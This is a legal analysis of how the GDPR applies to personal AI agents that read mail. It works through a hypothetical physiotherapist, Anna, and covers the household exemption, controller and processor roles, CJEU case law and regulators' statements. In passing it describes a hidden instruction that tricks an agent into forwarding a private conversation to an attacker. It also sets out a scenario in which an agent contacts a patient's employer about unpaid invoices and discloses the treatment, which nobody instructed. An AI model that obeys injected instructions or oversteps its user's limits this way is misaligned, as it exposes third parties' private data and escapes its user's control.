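The wording of Article 2(2)(c) supports exempting Anna, because the exemption depends on the activity, and hers was reading her own mail. In *Jehovan todistajat* the CJEU asked whether the "purpose" of an activity was to make data accessible to an unrestricted number of people. Anna had no such purpose, and only one outside address received the conversation. If the leak itself brought her under the GDPR, there would also be a timing problem, because her duty to secure the mailbox would begin only after the security had failed. That reading would also let an attacker turn a private person into a controller with legal duties by choosing her as a victim.

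The case for applying the GDPR starts with its aim of protecting people such as the 12 friends and relatives, who suffer the same harm whether or not the disclosure was deliberate. The CJEU reads the exemption strictly for that reason. An activity's purpose is also only one of the grounds in *Jehovan todistajat* for denying the exemption. Another is that the activity extends to a public space, and Ryneš lost on that ground although he wanted only to protect his home. In *Buivids*, the CJEU considered who could actually access the video. On this view, Anna's arrangement was open to outsiders from the start, because she chose an agent that acts on mail from anyone and sends messages without her approval.

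For version A, the arguments for keeping the exemption are stronger. Nearly every mailbox accepts mail from strangers, so that alone cannot make a mailbox public, and disclosing data to one thief is not publishing it. The arguments weaken if the agent posts the conversation on an open website and Anna leaves it there after finding out. The data then stay public by her own decision, which puts her close to Lindqvist's position. The arguments also weaken if she had let the agent answer strangers' questions about her mail. She would then lose the exemption because of that arrangement, even without the leak.

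### Two regulators, two approaches to private users

In its February statement on OpenClaw, the AP said that individual users remain responsible under the GDPR for what they do with such agents. This is correct for a user who uses the agent for work or publishes through it, but not for everyone who runs an agent at home, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts purely personal or household activities. The statement was public advice, so the AP did not have to show how the exemption would apply to a particular person.

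The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, addresses controllers and processors that use agents in its guide of the same month. The guide leaves out use "in the domestic sphere", while noting that such use may also have implications for compliance. This exclusion limits what the guide covers but does not establish that private users are exempt from the law. The two regulators therefore do not directly contradict each other, but neither explains where private use would end for someone like Anna in version A.

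### The AP's position on camera glasses

The AP has since addressed another private device that records people who did not choose it. On 22 September 2026 it warned wearers of camera glasses, such as those sold by Meta, about filming others. These glasses look increasingly like ordinary ones. *AP says sharing images from Meta glasses is not allowed* (Quell, 2026) reports the AP's view that sharing such images breaks the GDPR unless everyone in them has given permission. Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026) adds that exceptions sometimes apply to personal use, but that the privacy rules apply once someone shares the images or makes them public. The AP considered the small recording light on many glasses insufficient to inform bystanders, and advised hospitals, courts and religious buildings to ban the glasses in their house rules.

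On 19 November the AP went further and advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for now. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) describes the AP's study of six models on the Dutch market. The recording light on nearly all of them was hard to see and easy to tape over, and most kept filming with the light covered, although the manufacturers had said they would not. The AI functions sent data to outside servers, often outside the EU, and users learned too little about which companies received the data. Several models had security flaws that could let a person nearby view recordings or operate the camera. In a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly told the user that an ambulance was on its way when nobody had called one.

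Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) repeats the AP's earlier, broad claim that filming bystanders is "almost always" prohibited. *Ryneš* supports the AP's view that the GDPR applies, because the glasses film public spaces, but in the same judgment the CJEU accepted that a recording covered by data protection law can be lawful. Read literally, *Ryneš* would also cover a tourist who films a square for a family album. By contrast, the Polish regulator's *Inteligentne okulary* (UODO, 2026) says that people who record others with smart glasses for their own use are outside the GDPR until the use is no longer purely personal. The Swedish regulator's *Smart glasses* (IMY) applies the same rules to the glasses as to a mobile phone camera.

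The four judgments give more weight to whether the data reach an open-ended group of people than to sharing itself. Sharing is also too broad a test if it includes sending a holiday video to a sister, which is ordinary correspondence.

A mail agent has a better claim to the exemption than camera glasses do, because it works on messages that people sent to its user, while the glasses gather new data about passers-by. The two are otherwise alike. Correspondents and bystanders can seldom tell that the program or device is in use, their data go to companies they did not choose, and they have trouble doing anything about it afterwards. EenVandaag's *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?* (2026) reports that people who find images of themselves from camera glasses online have limited options.

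In November the AP also demanded that the makers of the glasses provide better security, a recording light that users cannot easily hide, and clear information about where data go. It had taken the same approach to doorbell cameras, which raise the same problem as Ryneš's camera. Security Management's *AP wil preventieve aanpak deurbelcamera's* reports that the AP received 370 complaints and 702 tips about private cameras in 2024, 20% more than the year before, and asked manufacturers to make privacy-friendly settings the default. Such settings can protect bystanders even when the device's owner is exempt.

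### What remains when the user is exempt

Under the last sentence of recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for processing personal data in household activities. Anna's exemption covers only her, so her model provider and chat platform cannot rely on it for their own handling of her friends' messages. Whether each company is a controller or a processor depends on what it decides and does. The same test determines whether the agent's developers are either.

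National law still applies to Anna herself. Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, a friend whose secrets reached a stranger could claim damages from her for an unlawful act. The friend would have to show that Anna had been careless and that her carelessness had caused the damage. The AP's warning against OpenClaw would help to show carelessness, but a court might expect less care from a private person with her own mailbox than from a medical practice. The friend would also have to pay to bring the case, whereas a complaint to the AP is free.

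Criminal law is more likely to apply to the person who sent the hidden instruction. Breaking into a computer is an offence in the Netherlands, although a court would have to decide whether tricking an agent into forwarding mail with text counts as breaking in. If the stranger then published or sold the conversation, the household exemption would not protect him. The 12 friends and relatives would then have the GDPR rights against him that they lack against Anna, but they would have to find out who he is before they could use them.

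## Who is controller and who is processor along the agent's supply chain

Suppose Anna's agent summarises the mail for her practice, and one email is from a patient with a painful knee. The text passes through a program that strangers wrote, a mail service, a model provider and perhaps a plug-in. If the patient later asks these parties for a copy of everything they hold about the knee, the GDPR obliges only a controller to answer. A controller also needs a legal ground for using the data and must inform the patient about that use. A processor has fewer duties, mainly to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and report breaches to the controller. A party that is neither has no such duties towards the patient.

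### Who decides why and how

Whether a party is a controller under Article 4(7) or a processor under Article 4(8) depends on who determines the purposes and means of the processing. The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) explain these as the "why" and the "how".

A processor may never decide the purpose of the processing, but it may decide some of the means. Only a controller may decide what the EDPB calls the "essential" means: which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who has access. Practical matters such as the choice of software and the details of security are non-essential. For example, when an employer hires a payroll company, the employer decides whom to pay, how much, and how long to keep the records. The payroll company can choose its own software and remain a processor.

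This line is hard to draw for standardised services. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, objected during the consultation on the guidelines that retention periods and security measures are often standard features of a processor's service. The EDPB's final text allows a processor to offer a ready-made service if the customer receives a detailed description of it and actively approves the essentials.

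Contracts help to identify the controller but are not decisive. A company that in fact decides why and how to process data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. Otherwise, as the EDPB points out, the parties could assign responsibility as they saw fit. Likewise, a business that stores its files with a large cloud company on take-it-or-leave-it terms remains the controller, because it chose the service for its own purposes. Its weak bargaining position does not justify accepting terms that break the law.

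The roles of controller and processor apply to particular operations, so one company can be a processor for some of what it does with an email and a controller for the rest. A controller does not need access to the data.

Under Article 26, parties that jointly determine the purposes and means are joint controllers. They do not need to have an agreement, because the EDPB also accepts "converging decisions", which complement each other and are both necessary for the processing. Inside Privacy's *CJEU's Advocate General Issues Opinion on Concept of Controller, Joint Controller, Processor* reports that the Advocate General took a similar view and asked whether each party had a "tangible impact" on the purposes and means. A company that merely earns a fee for its service has no purpose of its own and is a processor. Joint controllers must divide their duties in an arrangement, but data subjects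 can exercise their rights against any of them.

Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it requires a written contract between the two. A company may still be a processor without this contract, but both sides are then breaking the law and an authority can fine either.

### How the Court of Justice applies the test

The CJEU interprets "controller" broadly. *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018) concerned a German education company with a Facebook fan page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. The regional regulator ordered the company to take the page down because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company argued that it was not responsible for what Facebook did.

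The CJEU held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, even though it never saw the visitors' personal data. The company had set parameters for the statistics, based on its target audience and the aims of its promotion. Facebook wanted to improve its advertising and the company wanted to manage its publicity, but both helped determine the purposes and means of the processing.

In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's Like button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook as soon as the page loaded, whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account. The CJEU held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, since it had embedded the button to make its goods more visible on Facebook. The shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Someone who connects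 another company's tool to other people's data can therefore be responsible for sending the data to that company, but not for everything the company then does with them.

The CJEU's *Case C‑683/21* (2023) concerned an app for registering and monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. In spring 2020, Lithuania's National Public Health Centre asked an IT company to develop the app and had a say in its questions. The company released the app to the public, but the Centre never acquired it. The Lithuanian regulator fined the Centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's podcast *Bytesize Legal Updates*, the Centre argued that the company was the sole controller because the Centre had not authorised the release, while the company argued that it was merely a processor.

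The CJEU held that a body that commissions an app and helps determine the purposes and means of processing can be a controller even if it processes no data itself, has not agreed to the app's release and never acquires the app. The body is not a controller if it expressly objected before the app became available to the public. Parties can also be joint controllers without a formal arrangement between them.

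The court also ruled on fines for what a processor does. Under the CJEU's *Case C-683/21, Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2024), the notice of the judgment in the EU's Official Journal, an authority can fine a controller for processing that a processor carried out on its behalf. There are three exceptions:

- The processor pursued purposes of its own.
- The processor handled the data in a way that was incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements the controller had set.
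- Nobody could reasonably consider that the controller had consented to the way the processor handled the data.

This judgment matters for agents because it bases responsibility on the decision to have software made for a purpose, not on operating it. Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, regards it as the first Grand Chamber judgment on responsibility for AI tools, although the term "artificial intelligence" never appears in it. That goes too far, because the Lithuanian app asked its users set questions and the CJEU did not have to consider software that takes steps nobody planned.

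In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025), an unknown person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The CJEU held that the operator was a controller for the data in the advertisement, together with the person who had placed it. The operator had not written the advertisement, but it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms of use reserved the right to copy, distribute and pass on their content. It should have checked before publication whether advertisements contained sensitive data and whether the advertiser was entitled to publish them. The EU rules that shield hosting services from liability for their users' content did not exempt it from these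 duties.

For personal agents, *Russmedia* is most directly relevant to sites where agents post, such as Moltbook. The duty to check before publication does not apply to a model provider, because it does not publish its customers' prompts. But the court also gave weight to the terms of use, and that reasoning does apply to model providers, because a company that reserves the right to reuse what its customers send has a purpose of its own.

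### The roles in Anna's practice

None of these judgments concerned a personal agent. The table shows how their reasoning would apply to version B, the leak from Anna's physiotherapy practice. The last column gives an estimate of how likely a court is to agree.

| Party | Probable role | Reason | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Controller | She uses the agent for her practice and chose the mailbox, the model provider and the permissions. | High |
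| Authors of the open-source agent | None for the patients' data | They publish code, receive none of the mail and have no purpose of their own in it. | Fairly high |
| Model provider, business terms | Processor | It uses the prompts to supply answers to Anna and has agreed not to use them for itself. | Fairly high, if its practice matches the contract |
| Model provider, consumer terms | Controller for training models and other uses of its own | It decides on these uses and benefits from them. | High for training, lower for producing the answers |
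| Hosting company, if Anna rents a server | Processor | It stores the data for her, even if it does not know what they are. | High |
| Plug-in author | None if the data stay on Anna's machine; processor if the author's server handles them for her; controller if the author uses them for other ends | The role depends on where the data go and why. | High once the data flow is known |
| Mail service | Processor for stored mail; controller for traffic and billing data | Anna decides what to keep, while the service needs the other data to operate. | Fairly high, unless it analyses mail for its own purposes |
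| Attacker | Controller | He chose the conversation, the recipient and the purpose. | High once he has the data, lower for the forwarding itself |

The agent's developers may still be controllers for data unrelated to Anna's patients. An update check reveals the internet address of Anna's machine, which can be personal data, and whoever runs the update server decides what to do with it.

#### The model provider's two sets of terms

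An agent can use the same model under different terms. Business terms usually call the provider a processor and rule out training on customers' data. The provider is a processor when it only produces answers. Many providers also keep prompts for a time to detect misuse, and they are controllers for that processing if they do it for their own protection. The AEPD states more simply that a service acts as a processor when an agent sends it personal data in the course of the processing. It adds that the service may use the data for unrelated purposes, such as retraining models or security, and that the controller has to watch for this.

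Consumer terms often let the provider use conversations to improve its models unless the user objects. The provider is then a controller for that use, and Anna has disclosed health data to another controller, which requires a legal ground and an exception under Article 9. Her patients came for treatment and did not agree to this disclosure. Turning off training in the settings stops the provider from using the data to improve its models, but it does not create the written contract that Article 28 requires.

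A patient could go further and argue from *Fashion ID* that Anna and the provider are joint controllers for sending the emails to the provider. Like the clothes shop, Anna connected a company's tool to other people's data for her own benefit, and the company gained data from it. But the EDPB says that mutual benefit is only an indication of joint control, and Anna has no interest in training a model, whereas the shop wanted the publicity from the button. The argument is stronger if she accepted training in return for a free or cheaper service. Even then, she would not be a controller for the training itself.

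If the provider is outside the EU, sending it a prompt is also an international transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR. Anna may send the data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. Otherwise she normally needs safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses for transfers, which are separate from its clauses for processor contracts. If she contracts with an EU subsidiary that passes the prompts to its parent company outside the EU, the subsidiary makes the transfer, but Anna, as controller, must still know where the data go. The EDPB expects a processor to give its customer a list of any further processors it intends to use and their locations.

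#### Companies that the agent brings in

These rules assume that a person chooses each processor before any data move. An agent can add a company to the chain in the middle of a task, for example by pasting a patient's letter into an online translation service. If the service translates the letter only on Anna's behalf, it is her processor, but she has no contract with it and may not know that it received the letter.

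The AEPD also warns that an agent might accept a website's terms or give consent on its user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. The website could then claim a direct relationship with Anna that she never chose. The AEPD accepts such new relationships only if users can see who they are dealing with and the agent cannot give consent automatically without some form of control.

#### The mail service and the attacker

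In its example of an email service that only transmits messages, the EDPB normally regards the person from whom a message originates as the controller of the data in it. That applies to transmission, but once a patient's email has reached Anna's mailbox, she decides how long to keep it and whether an agent may read it, so she is the controller for those operations.

The better view is that the attacker is the controller for the forwarding, because he decided which data to take, who would receive them and why, and that Anna is responsible for having left her mailbox open to it. A mechanical reading of the example would make her the originator of the forwarded conversation because it was sent from her address. She and the attacker are not joint controllers, since they shared no purpose. Similarly, the EDPB treats an employee who takes data for private ends as a controller, though the employer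 may retain some responsibility if poor security made the misuse possible.

### If Anna's employer runs the agent

If Anna works for a clinic that installs the agent and connects it to staff mailboxes, the clinic is the controller. Anna acts under the clinic's authority, so she is neither a controller nor a processor, and Article 29 obliges her to follow the clinic's instructions. This is true even if she configures the agent herself and has wide discretion, because the EDPB attributes what staff do within an organisation's activities to the organisation. A patient who wants to see the agent's notes has to ask the clinic, and the clinic needs the contract with the model provider. The clinic is also the controller for what the agent records about Anna, such as the questions she asks it.

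The roles are less clear if Anna connects her own agent to her work mailbox without telling the clinic. If she uses it to answer patients faster, she is still doing the clinic's work, and the clinic probably remains the controller. The EDPB expects organisations to prevent unlawful use of data by their staff through measures such as training, so a clinic with no rules on agents would have difficulty blaming her. If she uses the agent to collect patients' addresses for her own practice, she becomes a controller herself.

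### When the agent does something nobody instructed

Suppose Anna, self-employed again, tells her agent to deal with unpaid invoices. It finds a patient who has not paid, takes the address of the patient's employer from an old email signature, and writes to the employer to ask for the money, mentioning the treatment. No attacker is involved. Anna never told the agent to contact employers and would have forbidden it if she had thought of it.

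#### The case for holding the deployer responsible

Under section V.A of the AEPD's guidance, the controller is responsible whatever means it uses, and an agent is one of those means. A controller that uses an agent must comply with the law, manage the new risks and consider whether the effects on people are proportionate. If the agent runs entirely locally, the AEPD sees no need for further analysis of who is liable. If the agent uses outside services, the controller should start from the relationship it would have with their providers if a person did the work, then include any processing the agent adds. It must also document the data flows and each party's role.

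According to a summary of the AEPD's position on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, an agent may carry out an operation, but legal responsibility for it lies with whoever deployed the agent and determined the purposes and essential means of the processing.

The AEPD states this result without much argument, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They start from the idea that the user sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. This raises a problem under Article 4(7), because a controller has to determine the means as well as the purpose, and Anna seems to have determined only the purpose. Reed and colleagues answer that deciding to use such an agent is itself a decision about both. Anna chose a tool that selects the steps itself, so she cannot treat those steps as separate from her own decision.

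The argument works well for the unpaid invoices. Anna wanted the money, and the agent pursued her purpose in a way she had not ruled out. If she could deny responsibility for the email to the employer, then the less she supervised the agent, the fewer duties she would have. The EDPB interprets "controller" broadly to avoid such gaps.

The precedents that Reed and colleagues cite give weaker support. They are regulators' actions against OpenAI over ChatGPT, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and the Dutch tax authority. By their account, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate when a scoring system marked benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, and the AP rejected this defence. But neither the Clearview case nor the Dutch one tested a step that the operator would have forbidden, because Clearview wanted a database of faces and the Dutch officials wanted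 applicants scored.

Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research. A rule that puts responsibility on customers suits such a company, although Reed and colleagues also argue that regulation should cover suppliers.

#### The case against the developers

Reed and colleagues also present much of the counter-argument in the same paper. They write that developers know more about their systems' limits than users do, that commercial secrecy keeps this knowledge from users, and that users therefore bear liability for risks they cannot understand or control.

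The objection, in GDPR terms, is that the developers determine the essential means. When they wrote OpenClaw's defaults for memory, transcripts and search, they decided which data to keep, for how long and who receives them. Anna may never have opened the settings. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how technology providers influence the purposes and means, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power.

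The EDPB's final text gives this objection some support. It says that someone who chooses to use another party's tool for their own purposes will likely decide the means of processing jointly with that party. It also cites *Jehovan todistajat*, a case about door-to-door preaching, in which the CJEU held that the religious community was a joint controller and that this did not require it to have access to the preachers' notes or to have given written instructions about them.

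The usual reply, that publishing code is not processing, is not enough on its own to show that a programmer is not a controller. A programmer who uploads a program to GitHub performs no operation on the mail of Anna's patients, but the CJEU held that the Lithuanian health centre could be a controller even though it had performed no operation on anyone's data.

The stronger reply is that joint controllers must help determine both the purposes and the means of processing, and the developers of an open-source agent do not determine the purposes. The health centre wanted an app to monitor people exposed to Covid-19, and the religious community organised the preaching for which its members took notes. The developers, by contrast, do not know that Anna exists and want nothing from her patients' mail. She can also change their defaults or the code itself. Recital 78 of the GDPR encourages the makers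 of products to take data protection into account, which suggests that the legislature did not regard them as controllers merely because they made the product.

This reply weakens as the developer gains an interest in the data. A company that publishes an agent and collects users' messages through it to improve its products is a controller for that collection, even if the code is open source. A company that gives an agent away to sell access to its own model is a borderline case, but the EDPB does not accept commercial benefit alone as a purpose of processing.

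Other laws can place duties on developers without making them controllers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a model and an agent built on it may have different providers with different obligations.

#### Why the agent cannot take over responsibility

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016), a processor that infringes the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing "shall be considered to be a controller" for that processing. If Anna had hired a bookkeeper who went beyond her instructions and used her patient list to sell insurance, the bookkeeper would become a controller for the selling, and under the Lithuanian judgment an authority could not fine Anna for it.

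The same rule does not apply to an agent that writes to a patient's employer, because Article 4(8) limits processors to natural or legal persons, public authorities, agencies and other bodies. "Agency" here means an organisation, not a software agent. The EDPB adds that a processor must be a separate entity from the controller. A program on Anna's computer is neither a person nor a body, and it cannot sign the contract that Article 28 requires, answer a patient's request or pay a fine.

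For the same reason, the exceptions in the Lithuanian judgment do not help Anna. They concern operations that a processor performs, and her agent is not a processor. If she could rely on them, nobody would be the controller for the email to the employer. Fining her as controller would also require intention or negligence.

The result may be different if a company runs the agent for Anna as a service. The AEPD regards such a company as a processor, and a company can be at fault. Anna could then argue that the email was incompatible with the arrangements she had set, and that an authority therefore may not fine her for it. This argument would help her only if she had set relevant arrangements. If she only gave an instruction to deal with unpaid invoices, the company could reply that writing to an employer was one way to do that.

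If Anna had expressly forbidden contact with employers, her position would be much better. The company probably still would not become a controller under Article 28(10), because the software simply went wrong and nobody there decided anything about this patient. But an authority can also fine a processor for acting outside or contrary to the controller's lawful instructions. If Anna hosted the agent herself, the same prohibition could count in her favour as a precaution, but no processor would be responsible for the agent's failure to follow it.

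## Ireland's intervention over agents that read private messages

A company that trains its models on the mail its customers' agents read is a controller for that training and needs its own legal basis for it. Several large technology companies had planned to train models this way, but on 4 December 2026 the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), announced that they had agreed not to.

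### What the DPC announced

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) reports the result of several weeks of talks with global technology companies for which the DPC is the lead authority in the EU. The DPC did not name the companies or say how many there were, and Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* identifies them only as big tech companies.

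Several of these companies had intended to train their models on data extracted when a user's agent or a similar tool interacted with private message services, such as email and direct messaging. The DPC obtained commitments that training on private communications "will not now happen". In its view, such training seriously intrudes on the private space of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. The DPC said it would work to ensure that the companies keep these commitments and would take further action where necessary.

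The DPC also considered people who write to someone who uses an agent. They probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may read and process their data. The friend who wrote about her brother's stroke is in this position. The DPC said that this raises significant issues, but it did not say what a user or a company must do about them.

The DPC's position on special category data is less strict. Companies may not use such data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which leaves open that some training could comply. Several companies have promised not to use such data, and the talks continue. The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training. Account holders can do this in their settings, but people who only send them email have no such settings.

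The text of the commitments is not public, so it is hard to tell what they cover. If a user asks an agent to summarise the friend's email and then discusses a reply with it, the company might treat that discussion as a private communication or as an ordinary conversation with its product. It is also unclear how the company would treat a note in the agent's memory about the stroke. Calendars, photos and shared documents are full of other people's data too, but they are not messages.

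### Meta's launch and Google's advertising policy

Meta, one of the companies the DPC supervises, came closest to replying publicly. It launched its personal agent, Muse, in the EU on 7 December and announced the launch in *Meet Muse* (2026). GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that Meta excludes interactions containing private messages, including emails and Instagram direct messages, from model training. Meta also says it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems.

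Meta can still use other interactions with Muse for training unless the user turns off a setting that is on by default. Turning it off also withdraws earlier interactions from future development. The exclusion of private messages is consistent with the commitments the DPC described, but it does not prove that Meta was among the companies that made them. How well the exclusion protects users depends on how Meta recognises an interaction that contains a private message, such as when a user copies part of an email into the chat.

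Companies can also use mail for purposes other than training. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, reports that Google updated its privacy policy in October to make clear that it may personalise advertisements with information that users share through Personal Intelligence. This feature connects Gmail and other apps to Google's AI services. Google does not use the content of Gmail for targeted advertising by default, but connecting Gmail to certain services can change that. If Google personalised advertisements this way in the EU, it would not conflict with a promise about training.

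### Reading mail and training on it

The DPC limited its statement to training. It neither approved nor prohibited agents that read mail to sort or answer it. It said only that it would continue to assess other issues with agents alongside the other European authorities.

Drafting replies and training a model differ in ways that matter legally. A patient who writes to Anna wants an answer, so an agent that drafts one serves the patient's purpose, whereas training serves a company purpose unrelated to the patient. Training is also harder to reverse. Anna can delete an email and, with some effort, the agent's copies of it, but a model may have memorised passages that nobody can cleanly remove. The correspondent's lack of awareness, which the DPC stressed, is nevertheless the same in both cases. Even an agent that never contributes to training needs a legal ground for reading what other people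 wrote.

### Why Anna's consent is not enough

In version A, where Anna's mailbox is private, the household exemption probably frees her from this requirement. In version B, where the mailbox is for a physiotherapy practice, she needs a legal basis under Article 6 to process the data of everyone who appears in the mail.

The consent Anna gives when she connects her mailbox covers only her own data. She cannot waive her patients' rights, and a patient cannot consent for the sister he mentions in an email.

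Anna could ask her correspondents for consent, but she needs it before the agent processes their emails, and the agent reads a stranger's first email within minutes of its arrival. Existing patients could sign a form at their next appointment. Their consent would be valid only if they could refuse without losing treatment, and Anna would have to keep emails from anyone who refused or later withdrew consent away from the agent.

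The other grounds cover little of what the agent does. Anna has contracts with her patients, but the CJEU held in a 2023 case about Meta that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to that contract. Physiotherapists made appointments without agents for decades, so using one is not indispensable. Dutch law requires Anna to keep patient files, but it does not require her to use a language model to read her mail. That leaves legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f).

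### Legitimate interests in three steps

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, set out three conditions for this ground, all of which must be met. The controller or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the data subject's interests and rights must not override it. The guidelines concern data that companies collect from public websites, but the conditions apply to any controller.

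Anna's interest is in answering patients promptly and spending fewer evenings on administration. In a 2024 case about a tennis association that had passed members' data to sponsors for payment, the CJEU rejected the AP's stricter view and held that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is lawful. Anna's interest easily meets this condition, provided that she can state it more precisely than "using AI".

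*Necessity.* Anna has to ask whether she could achieve the same result just as effectively with less intrusion. Her default installation fails this test because an agent does not need ten years of old messages, notes about each correspondent or permission to send in order to sort today's mail. Since she cannot limit the permission to part of a mailbox, she could set up a separate address for appointments and connect the agent only to that. A mail program with simple sorting rules might even be enough, without a language model.

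Suppose that the agent reads only the appointments address and drafts replies for Anna to approve. Her patients' side of the balance then includes the kind of data, what could happen to them if it leaked, and what they could reasonably expect. They expect her to read their messages, and probably to use ordinary office software, but few would expect a company abroad to receive the text. Anna can shift the balance in her favour by using business terms that exclude training, deleting transcripts quickly, turning off the agent's memory, and offering a telephone number to people who prefer to avoid the agent. Patients can object under Article 21, and she must then stop using their data in this way unless she has compelling reasons to continue.

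For ordinary messages, such as a supplier's invoice or a request to move an appointment, this limited agent would probably pass. Reasonable people could disagree, because no court has weighed the use of a mail agent against a correspondent's expectations.

The result is different for the company that wants to train on the same mail. Improving a product is a legitimate interest, and the company could argue that a model learns things from real messages that it would not learn from invented ones. It could also offer to remove names first. But one of the safeguards the EDPB recommends for scraping is to collect only freely accessible data, and a mailbox is private. The senders do not know about the training, so they cannot object to it, and they get nothing in return. The DPC did not publish its reasons for considering such training unlawful, but the balancing test is enough to support that view.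 Asking the user to opt in would not solve the problem, because the user's consent again covers only the user.

### Health data and other sensitive information

To process special category data, such as a patient's description of an illness, a controller needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) in addition to a ground under Article 6. Legitimate interests are not among those exceptions.

The CJEU interprets the ban broadly. In the 2023 Meta case it held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time, the ban applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. An agent that fetches a day's mail in one batch can easily collect data in this way.

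One exception is explicit consent, but sending an email about an illness is not an express statement that software may analyse it. Another covers data that the data subject has manifestly made public, and emailing one person does not make the data public. The exception for vital interests is meant for emergencies in which the person cannot consent.

As a physiotherapist, Anna can rely on the health care exception in Article 9(2)(h). It allows processing that is necessary for treatment or for managing care, under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy, and Dutch law extends it to the running of a practice. She may therefore read and store a patient's description of a painful knee, and may use a processor to help her. It is debatable whether giving the message to an agent is "necessary", and the answer again depends on how much she lets the agent see. The exception does not cover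 a provider that trains on her patients' messages for its own benefit, and Anna would also breach her duty of secrecy by giving the messages to such a provider.

People outside health care have more difficulty finding an exception under Article 9. If a customer emails a plumber that she will be at chemotherapy on Tuesday, he has received health data with no obvious exception to cover it. A strict reading of Article 9 would prevent him from even saving the email on his computer. The problem predates agents, but regulators have had little reason to pursue it while such emails sat unread in an archive. It becomes more pressing when an agent sends the sentence to a model provider and saves a note about the customer's cancer.

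#### Does the search engine exception extend to a mailbox?

The CJEU has once relaxed the ban on processing sensitive data for a controller that could not avoid such data. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), four people in France had asked Google to remove certain links from the results for their names. The links led to pages including an article connecting a man with the Church of Scientology and reports of a conviction for sexual assaults on children. The court held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google therefore had to examine a link when the person concerned asked it to, but did not have to check the whole web in advance.

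The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant when a company scrapes public websites to train a model and picks up sensitive data. The collection of that data must be "incidental and residual", and the company must take measures to prevent its collection and spread. The EDPB wants each case analysed and advises companies to leave out websites that structurally contain certain types of data.

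The same idea could reasonably apply to email, because neither the plumber nor his agent can know that an email mentions cancer until one of them has read it. If the ban applied in full from the start, spam filters would violate it every day.

But the comparison fails on several points. The web pages in *GC and Others* were already public, and the court had to consider internet users' interest in finding them. Nobody has a comparable interest in a patient's email. The people who complained about Google had found the links by searching for their own names. Anna's correspondents cannot discover what her agent has stored, so they would never make the request on which the court's solution depends. Anna also has greater powers than a search engine indexing the whole web, because she decides which mailbox to connect.

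Above all, people write to a physiotherapist about their health, so the health data in her mailbox are not incidental. If the EDPB's advice on websites also applies to mailboxes, hers is a source to exclude. The plumber has a better case for letting an agent read an occasional message about an illness, as long as the agent keeps no note of the illness. But he too would be relying on an extension that no court has approved and on guidelines that are not yet final.

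The law may become more lenient. The EU institutions are negotiating a digital package, and the Commission's original proposal for it included a new exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the privacy activist Max Schrems warned that the changes would give AI companies access to everything people have ever entered into digital systems.

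### Telling people about the agent

The GDPR requires controllers to inform people about the use of their data. Article 13 applies when the data come from the person concerned, as when a patient writes to Anna about his own knee. She must give him this information at the time she obtains the data. Article 14 applies when the data come from someone else, as when the patient mentions that his sister has depression.

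In both cases the information includes who the controller is, the purposes and legal ground for the processing, who receives the data, and the person's rights. Under Article 14 Anna must also say what kinds of data she holds and where she got them. She normally has a reasonable period of up to one month to do so. But if she intends to disclose the data to another recipient, she must inform the person by the time she first discloses it. The GDPR's definition of a recipient is wide enough to include a processor, so if an agent sends new mail straight to a model provider, Anna could have only a few seconds to inform the person.

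Article 14(5) contains four exceptions:

- The person already has the information.
- Informing the person is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The controller must then protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the information.
- EU or national law expressly provides for obtaining or disclosing the data and protects the person's interests.
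- The data must remain confidential under a duty of professional secrecy.

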